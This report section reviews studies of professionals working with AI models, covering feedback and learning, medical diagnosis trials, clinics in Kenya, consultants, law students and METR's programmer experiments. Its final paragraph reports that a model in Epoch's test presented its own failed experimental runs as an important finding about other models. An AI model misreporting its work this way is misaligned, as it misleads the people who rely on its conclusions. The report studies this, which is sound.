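
### Feedback and the chance to learn

An explanation may be of little use to someone who never finds out whether the explained answer was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 review. Only 10 gave outcome feedback, meaning they told participants the correct answers as they worked. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases. Berger and colleagues argue in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this design partly explains the pessimistic average.

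| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions. Only the interval for explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero. The evidence that explanations alone are associated with a loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that explanations and feedback together produce synergy, which comes from 24 effect sizes. The difference between these two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability of being positive. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

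Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may differ from those without it in many other ways. Most of the ten with feedback used classification or prediction tasks, such as screening baggage X-rays or forecasting basketball games, and only one had a creation task. If participants in those ten studies happened to be better matched with the AI, synergy would have been higher even if nobody had seen a correct answer. Berger and colleagues added the features from the 2024 review to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results held in all 12 versions. This makes the obvious alternatives less likely but cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

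In one of the ten studies, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 participants. On average, the pairs beat both the people alone and the AI alone, but only because people followed the AI when it was right. On every item the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, so whatever they learned from feedback was not enough to protect them from its errors. The pairs achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain possible if people had always chosen correctly when to follow the AI. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the pairs' advantage held for the reviews but not for the LSAT.

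Berger and colleagues offer a reasonable partial answer. Most studies report one average over all cases, including the early ones, when people had little chance to learn, so feedback might help more than it appears to. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people did learn to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task offered clues about when to do so.

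Getting the feedback may be the harder problem for professionals. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and a lawyer may never learn whether a contract clause would have survived in court. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Their press release, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), adds that it is still unclear how the results apply to language models. A chatbot could give personal feedback and explanations, but it would help only if its user could also find out what was right.

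### What an average can tell one professional

The results differ so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. In the 2024 review, 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between comparisons rather than sampling error. For generative AI, the figure was 93.8%.

The variances that Vaccaro and colleagues report make a rough prediction for a new setting possible. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them should lie between about −2.4 and 1.9 for synergy, and between −0.6 and 1.9 for augmentation. The same assumption gives the share of settings in which the pair should pass each test:

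| Setting | Share expected to show a gain |
|---|---|
| Augmentation, all settings | 84% |
| Synergy, all settings | 42% |
| Synergy, human stronger alone | 71% |
| Synergy, AI stronger alone | 32% |

The 42% is close to the experimental result of 44% of comparisons showing synergy in decision tasks scored by accuracy. Synergy is therefore not rare, even though the average is negative. In roughly one setting in six, AI should make people perform worse than they did alone. A professional can predict the result better by knowing which partner is stronger at a task than by knowing only the average, but the prediction will still often be wrong.

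The participants were often not professionals. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review. Pooled synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, but the interval for experts, from −0.51 to 0.04, is too wide to show that the two groups do equally badly. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. The average might therefore understate what a motivated professional would gain, although experts also have less room to improve on tasks they already do well.

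People also differ in how well they work with a model. Riedl and Weidmann used the ChatBench data to estimate each person's ability to answer questions alone and with a model. The correlation between the two abilities was at most about 0.64, and at least 38% of the variation in ability with a model could not be predicted from solo ability. People whose prompts showed a better grasp of what the model knew did better with it, but no better alone. Weaker participants gained the most, which narrowed the gap in ability by about 59%. An excellent lawyer therefore may not be excellent at working with a model. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person alone, so this report calls them augmentation.

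Of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review, 332 came from single sessions, and all came from artificial laboratory or online settings. Someone who has used the same model every day for a year may know its weaknesses well, or may have stopped checking its output. The pooled results cannot show which, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not cover long-term effects on learning or skill.

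Short sessions are also unlikely to reveal rare errors. A referee raised this objection to the first version of the 2024 review, in a report published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about unusual cases, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. At that rate, a participant who works through 30 cases would meet an error in about one session out of 33. The referee expected that pairs would rarely beat improving AI on average performance, but thought supervision would still be needed. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and added their suggestion to weight errors by severity.

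Finally, the models in the experiments are old by the time the results appear, because *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers and peer review takes time. The trial with Boston Consulting Group appeared in a journal in 2026 but tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which read the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, is several generations newer.

As models improve, AI will outperform humans on more tasks. If the pattern of the 2024 review holds, professionals will gain more from using a model, but fewer of them will do better with the model than it does alone. The break-even formula for human review leads to the same prediction. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody has yet followed the same professionals through several generations of models to test it.

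## What happens when doctors work with a model?

The evidence is better for medicine than for any other profession, because several trials have scored doctors alone, a model alone and the two together on the same written cases. Doctors usually gave better answers with a model than without one, but they did not clearly beat the model alone in any of these trials. Studies of real patients are rarer, and their results are harder to interpret.

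### Two trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues ran the trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. They took its six cases from an unpublished collection, so the cases could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Each case gave a real patient's history, examination findings and test results. The physicians had an hour to work through as many as they could. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing who had written the answer. The scores are therefore percentages of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly.

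GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined step by step. The prompt gave instructions but no worked examples (a zero-shot prompt). The researchers entered it with each case and its questions three times, which produced 18 answers, compared with 244 from the physicians. Goh and colleagues called this comparison exploratory. They had chosen the size of the trial to compare the two groups of physicians, and they did not adjust the statistics for the extra comparisons.

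The physicians had to write their own prompts, and 15 of the 25 who had GPT-4 used such tools less than once a month, if at all. Goh and colleagues suggested that the researchers' better prompt might explain the model's lead. Later evidence gives this idea little support. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of physicians' chat logs. Some physicians had pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short searches, and no approach was associated with higher scores.

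Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025), tested decisions about what to do next for a patient. Such decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy. Expert panels therefore drew up scoring lists that gave points for every reasonable answer. The lists were so thorough that a score of 40% does not imply poor care.

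The 92 physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Physicians using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

The researchers think that consulting the model may have made physicians pause to consider the patient's circumstances. But they acknowledge that physicians could also have gained points without making better decisions by borrowing from the model's long answers, since the scoring didn't deduct points for wrong answers. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from better thinking and how much from longer answers.

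The tie between the physicians and their model did not last. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, five months after the treatment trial ended.

| Median score | Treatment cases | Diagnosis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without a model | 34% | 74% |
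| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |

On the treatment cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as the best model then available, but o1-preview later scored more than 40 points higher than they had. The true gap may be smaller, because different graders scored the newer answers and the scoring still favoured long ones. The physicians did not have o1-preview, and they might have scored much higher with it. The comparison therefore shows how quickly the standard for synergy can rise, but not how well physicians would do with the newer model.

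### A system that compares the two answers

In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians had an ordinary chatbot and decided how to use it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 standing instructions that organised the collaboration. They recruited 70 physicians and reused the first trial's six diagnosis cases and scoring.

In one group, 43 doctors first answered each case with their usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The other 27 gave the model the case at the start and read its analysis before writing their answers. In both groups, the model had to analyse the case independently and list five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.

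The system then listed all the candidate diagnoses in a table. For each one, the table showed whether the physician, the model or both had proposed it, with a short comment on the evidence for and against. Physicians could therefore see where they and the model differed without searching a long reply. They could also question the model about anything in the table before submitting a final answer.

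In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion before they gave theirs and 82% when it gave a second opinion, against 75% with ordinary resources. The model alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, a rounded median). The difference between the model alone and either group that used it was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 answers from the model, too few to show that physicians with the model did as well as the model alone.

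Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way physicians worked with the model, because unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot, so the comparison is between two trials held a year apart, and the later participants had more experience with such tools. In the second-opinion group, the 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. This objection does not apply to the group in which the model went first, which did slightly better than the second-opinion group.

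The order made a clearer difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on these when the model went first, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. One possible reason is that the model copied the physician's answer when it went second. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. The model copied even though it had been told to disregard the physician's answer. A second opinion is less useful if the model has already seen the physician's answer, and its agreement should offer little reassurance. Physicians can avoid the problem by writing down their own answer and not showing it to the model until it has replied.

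The system also made some answers worse. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. Nearly all the drops were a single point, while more than half the gains were two points or more. In about a tenth of the second-opinion cases, the model failed to produce the comparison table.

### Explanations, speed and rare diseases

Results differ among other trials published in 2026. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of an explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without a model. The rest saw answers that GPT-4 had generated in advance, in one of three forms.

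| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

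Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. Spitzer and colleagues think it allowed radiologists to see where an argument went wrong. They suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth, yet doctors often ask a chatbot for such a list.

However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists received better advice as well as a better explanation. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, though that left fewer cases where advice could make a difference. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only four to seven cases per group. With all three forms of advice, GPT-4 alone did better than the radiologists it advised.

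A model can also save time without improving the diagnosis. Prof. Valmed is a medical assistant built on a language model and certified for sale in the European Union. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested it with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, on three cases of rheumatic disease. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), physicians using the system gave the right diagnosis 33.3% of the time and took 94 seconds per case. Those using their usual resources were right 35.0% of the time and took 206 seconds. The system alone was right 33.3% of the time.

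A busy clinic might value getting the same accuracy in less than half the time, but the risk is that physicians stop looking too soon. In the Prof. Valmed group, physicians were right 22% of the time before they opened the system and 33% afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, a gain of 18 percentage points compared with 11 for accuracy. There were only three cases, so a different choice of diseases might have changed any of these results.

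A system working alone succeeded on rare-disease cases about twice as often as the doctors it assisted. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RareLens*, which collects answers from several models and has learned how much weight to give each. They tested it with 23 physicians on 1,287 past cases, including 371 of rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if every step was right, from suspecting a rare disease to diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. RareLens alone succeeded in 21.3% of rare cases (about 79 patients), physicians with its help in 10.0% (about 37), and unaided physicians in 0.8% (three).

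This strict criterion makes the gap look larger than it is at any one step. At the first step, RareLens recognised 78% of the rare diseases, assisted physicians 57% and unaided physicians 37%. A case missed there could not be recovered later, so RareLens's lead over assisted physicians grew from about 1.4 to 1 at the first step to more than 2 to 1 by the last.

The physicians committed to an answer before they saw the system's. They then corrected about half of their screening errors and changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. The changes helped overall, but the other half of the errors remained. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians distrusted algorithms or held on to their first impressions, though the study measured neither. Answering first cannot fully explain the remaining errors, because Everett's second-opinion group also answered first and came much closer to its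 model's performance. Doctors may find it especially hard to judge a surprising suggestion about a disease they have never seen.

Subtracting the reported scores gives approximate augmentation and synergy for each trial, in percentage points:

| Trial | Doctors alone | With model | Model alone | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 | +2 | −16 |
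| Treatment decisions, ordinary GPT-4 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 goes first | 75 | 85 | 87 | +10 | −2 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 as second opinion | 75 | 82 | 87 | +7 | −5 |
| Rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 35.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Rare diseases, every step right | 0.8 | 10.0 | 21.3 | +9.2 | −11.3 |

Every figure for synergy is negative, although chance could explain the small ones. The rheumatology result is perhaps the most disappointing, because the physicians and the system were about equally accurate alone and still gained nothing by working together. There were only three cases, so both may have made mistakes on the same ones.

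### What a written case leaves out

A clinical officer in Nairobi, who sees patients on her own like a nurse practitioner, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She credited a model that checks her work during the visit. "That's something I would have missed on any other day", she told a reporter (Michigan Public, 2026).

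The "model alone" in these trials works from a clinician's notes. In a vignette, someone has already asked the right questions, examined the patient, chosen the tests and removed most of the irrelevant detail. An abnormal heart sound, for example, would appear as a line of text, and the reader would only have to interpret it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation may make models look better than they would on messier information. Everett and colleagues add that models are trained on large collections of text that include such cases, so the format may suit them.

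Doctors, by contrast, lose some of their usual advantages when they work from a vignette. They usually can't notice that a patient is in more pain than the notes suggest, repeat a question that got a vague answer, or start a treatment and change their minds when they see the patient a week later.

Giving the doctor and the model the same written case also makes it harder for the pair to beat either alone. They have almost the same evidence about the patient, so the doctor can add only what they know or how they reason. According to Kong and colleagues' theory of overlapping evidence, someone who ignores a large overlap can beat a model only within a narrow range of accuracy. In a real consultation the doctor has also seen and touched the patient, so a pair that fails to beat the model on paper might still beat it in a clinic.

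It is uncertain how much difference this makes, because few experiments let doctors gather the information themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by GPT-4o. In some consultations, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations, using only the information the doctor had gathered.

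The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The result is promising, but the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the unassisted doctors look anything up. Some of the gain might have disappeared if those doctors could have used a search engine. At least one of the researchers was also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

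Doctors may not keep their advantage in taking a history either. Barone and colleagues describe a 2026 study of AMIE, Google's medical model, in 100 simulated cases that each ran over several visits. Specialists judged its decisions about patients' care to be no worse than those of 21 primary care physicians, within a margin set in advance. Real patients, however, may forget their medication, contradict themselves or fail to return.

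### Emergency patients in Boston

Studies of real patients are stronger evidence than studies of vignettes, even when they answer a narrower question. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 (the full version of o1-preview) the text in each patient's health record at three points during the visit. Two experienced physicians also diagnosed the same patients from text. Two other physicians graded the lists of diagnoses without being told whether a person or a model had written them, and could seldom guess.

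| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients first arrived and their records contained the least information. At that point, it diagnosed 51 patients correctly or nearly so, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients.

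Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as quoted in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The study weakens the objection that models succeed only on tidy cases. But nurses and doctors had examined the patients and written the records, and the two physicians compared with the model gave their opinions without examining anyone. An emergency doctor must also decide how urgently a patient needs treatment and where to send them, which may matter more at first than the exact diagnosis. Since no physician worked with o1, the study cannot show whether a physician using the model would have done better than the model alone.

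### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The most extensive evidence on doctors or similar clinicians using a model with real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there are treated by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's AI Consult, the tool that the officer with the infant patient used.

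AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and checks the electronic record whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the history, diagnosis or medication. A green mark means it found no problem. Yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision. In an earlier version, officers had to request advice and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also found that advice had to arrive early, because officers were reluctant to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient.

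Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Officers also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, though some officers may just have learned what to write to avoid one. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried it out.

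The randomized trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the other patients.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The direction of the effect probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients without the model and 90 with it, while another had 401 and 1,088. The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues translate this interval into a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one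 more.

Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the model, with odds about 70% higher for each. Several things may explain why patients did not measurably benefit. Only about 2% of treatments failed in either group, so even a useful tool could prevent just a few failures per 1,000 patients. Penda also audits its officers regularly, which left less to improve. And a model that reminds officers to write fuller notes may raise the experts' ratings more than it improves the care.

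Officers also ignored much of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the experts' view, 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Relying too little on the advice therefore seems to have been a larger problem than relying on it too much, even though officers had to acknowledge the warning before proceeding.

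The model cost about four cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The trial found no sign that the model harmed anyone, but it could have missed rare harms. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

Neither the Kenyan studies nor the Boston one compared doctors alone, the model alone and the two together. That comparison would be difficult with real patients, because testing the model alone would still require someone to examine the patient and decide what to write down. That person's judgement would affect the model's score.

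## What happens when lawyers, consultants and programmers do?

Several medical trials scored the model alone, so researchers could test for synergy. The best-known experiments in consulting, law and programming did not score the model alone, so they show only whether people work better with a model than without one. Consultants and law students usually worked better with one, except on a case chosen to be hard for GPT-4. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers were slower with a model. An attempt to repeat that trial ran into difficulties, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without a model.

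### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The strategy case, where GPT-4 made consultants more likely to give a wrong answer, was half of a larger experiment. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 people, about 7% of Boston Consulting Group's consultants below management level. They asked 385 of them to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, a job that suited the model. The job had 18 parts, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

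| Group | Average grade | Parts completed | Minutes to reach the last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 4.4 | 82% | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 91% | 61 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 5.9 | 93% | 65 |

Grades rose by about a third. Consultants in every group had reason to try hard, because the results could affect their bonuses. Design students with experience in footwear later regraded all 18 parts and found an even larger gain, but when they rated each shoe idea separately for creativity, the gain was only 12% to 14%. GPT-4 seems to have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

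The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand and chosen ones for which GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts. A firm might therefore expect a gain of a third on work it already knows suits the model, but not across consulting as a whole.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what a model can do a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. The strategy case lay beyond this frontier, because GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone just pasted in the material. The consultants were therefore probably better at this task than the model, and using it made them perform worse.

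Using GPT-4 also made their mistakes harder to notice. After statistical adjustment, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7.1 out of 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. Correct recommendations written without it averaged 6.0. The groups produced only 105 wrong recommendations in total, so the first figure is imprecise.

The researchers acknowledge that a single case is weak evidence of where the frontier lies. The frontier has also moved a long way since 2023. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, tried a much newer model for *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) and found it still well behind people in parts of many tasks. The gaps were harder to describe because they no longer came from "simple errors or hallucinations".

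### A model or a second colleague?

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports an experiment that compared giving people AI with giving them a human teammate. Nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on real product-development problems in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave some individuals and some pairs access to GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

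The 2025 working paper compares each group's solutions with those of individuals who had no model, in standard deviations:

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with a model did about as well as two people without one. On average, a second person added almost nothing once the first had a model. But pairs with a model were the most likely to produce a solution in the top tenth. That may matter more than the average to a company that needs one excellent product and can discard the rest.

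The model also partly filled the role of a colleague from another department. Research staff working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketable ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. However, the pairs were formed for a single day, and colleagues who have worked together for years may help each other more.

Nobody scored the model working alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the employees contributed. They may have chosen well among the model's suggestions or mostly submitted what it wrote.

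### Law students with two kinds of tool

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial of GPT-4 in legal work. The researchers gave law students realistic tasks and graded the results without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

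Two newer kinds of tool might do better. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer, so a lawyer can check them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with Vincent, a legal tool that uses retrieval.

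The trial ran in October and early November 2024 with 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the Michigan law school's magazine, working lawyers helped develop the six tasks, which included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with no AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random. Comparing the same students under all three conditions reduces the risk that one tool looks better because stronger students happened to use it.

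Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial. Productivity, measured as points earned per minute, also rose in five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 38% to 115% with Vincent and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

The tools differed in how often they led to invented material, the problem behind court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but included some invented answers. Those who used Vincent, which retrieves legal sources, included about as many as students working without AI. This would be expected if retrieval helps, but the two tools also differed in other ways, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of retrieval. It also did not test a reasoning model with access to legal sources.

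The participants were also students. A partner who has practised for 20 years might save less time on a familiar contract, but would be more likely to notice that a cited case does not exist. A later trial by Schwarcz, also with law students, tested whether working with AI affects what they can do without it. He explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in a task did better later, even after the researchers took it away. This is encouraging for training, but the trial did not measure what happens to experienced lawyers over several years.

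### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial with programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

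Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken about 48.

These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They often knew which file to change and which unwritten conventions to follow, information the model lacked. Explaining the task, waiting for code and correcting it could easily take longer than writing the code themselves. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time by using the model, so the result is weak evidence about programmers in general.

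METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs by themselves. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The results that METR (2026) published in February point towards a gain:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
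| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, those who had been in the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One told METR that they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 by hand.

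Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer submits only the five on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made the problem worse.

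The measurements had other weaknesses. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some said the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two conditions did not always produce the same work.

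*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. Using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it found a speedup of 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess. The result suggests that correcting for selection need not imply the very large gains some developers report, at least for the tools of late 2025.

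Self-reports could avoid the problem of developers refusing to work without AI, but the first trial shows how wrong they can be. In May, METR (2026) described a survey that asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. METR considers surveys a useful complement but a flawed one, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Asking about value separately is a good idea, because a developer may use an agent to do many things quickly that were hardly worth doing.

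Faster coding also does not speed up a whole project by the same amount. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and a model halves that, the project takes 15% less time, provided the new code does not need more review.

### What current models do alone

None of these experiments measured synergy. The researchers could have given the same written task to the model alone and graded its answer with the others, which would have been easier than extending a trial with patients.

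| Experiment | Model or tool | People alone | People with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procter & Gamble | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal tasks, 2024 | o1-preview; Vincent | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR's first trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR's second trial | Various, including agents | Yes | Yes | No |

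Other research compares models with professionals but doesn't test the two working together. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), reports that graders rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. The review also points out that OpenAI was testing the kind of product it sells and that the graders often disagreed. Models have improved a good deal since then.

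Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model worked without human help and had one attempt, its own workspace and roughly the information a new employee would get.

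*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An employee who read only its conclusion could have repeated the mistake.

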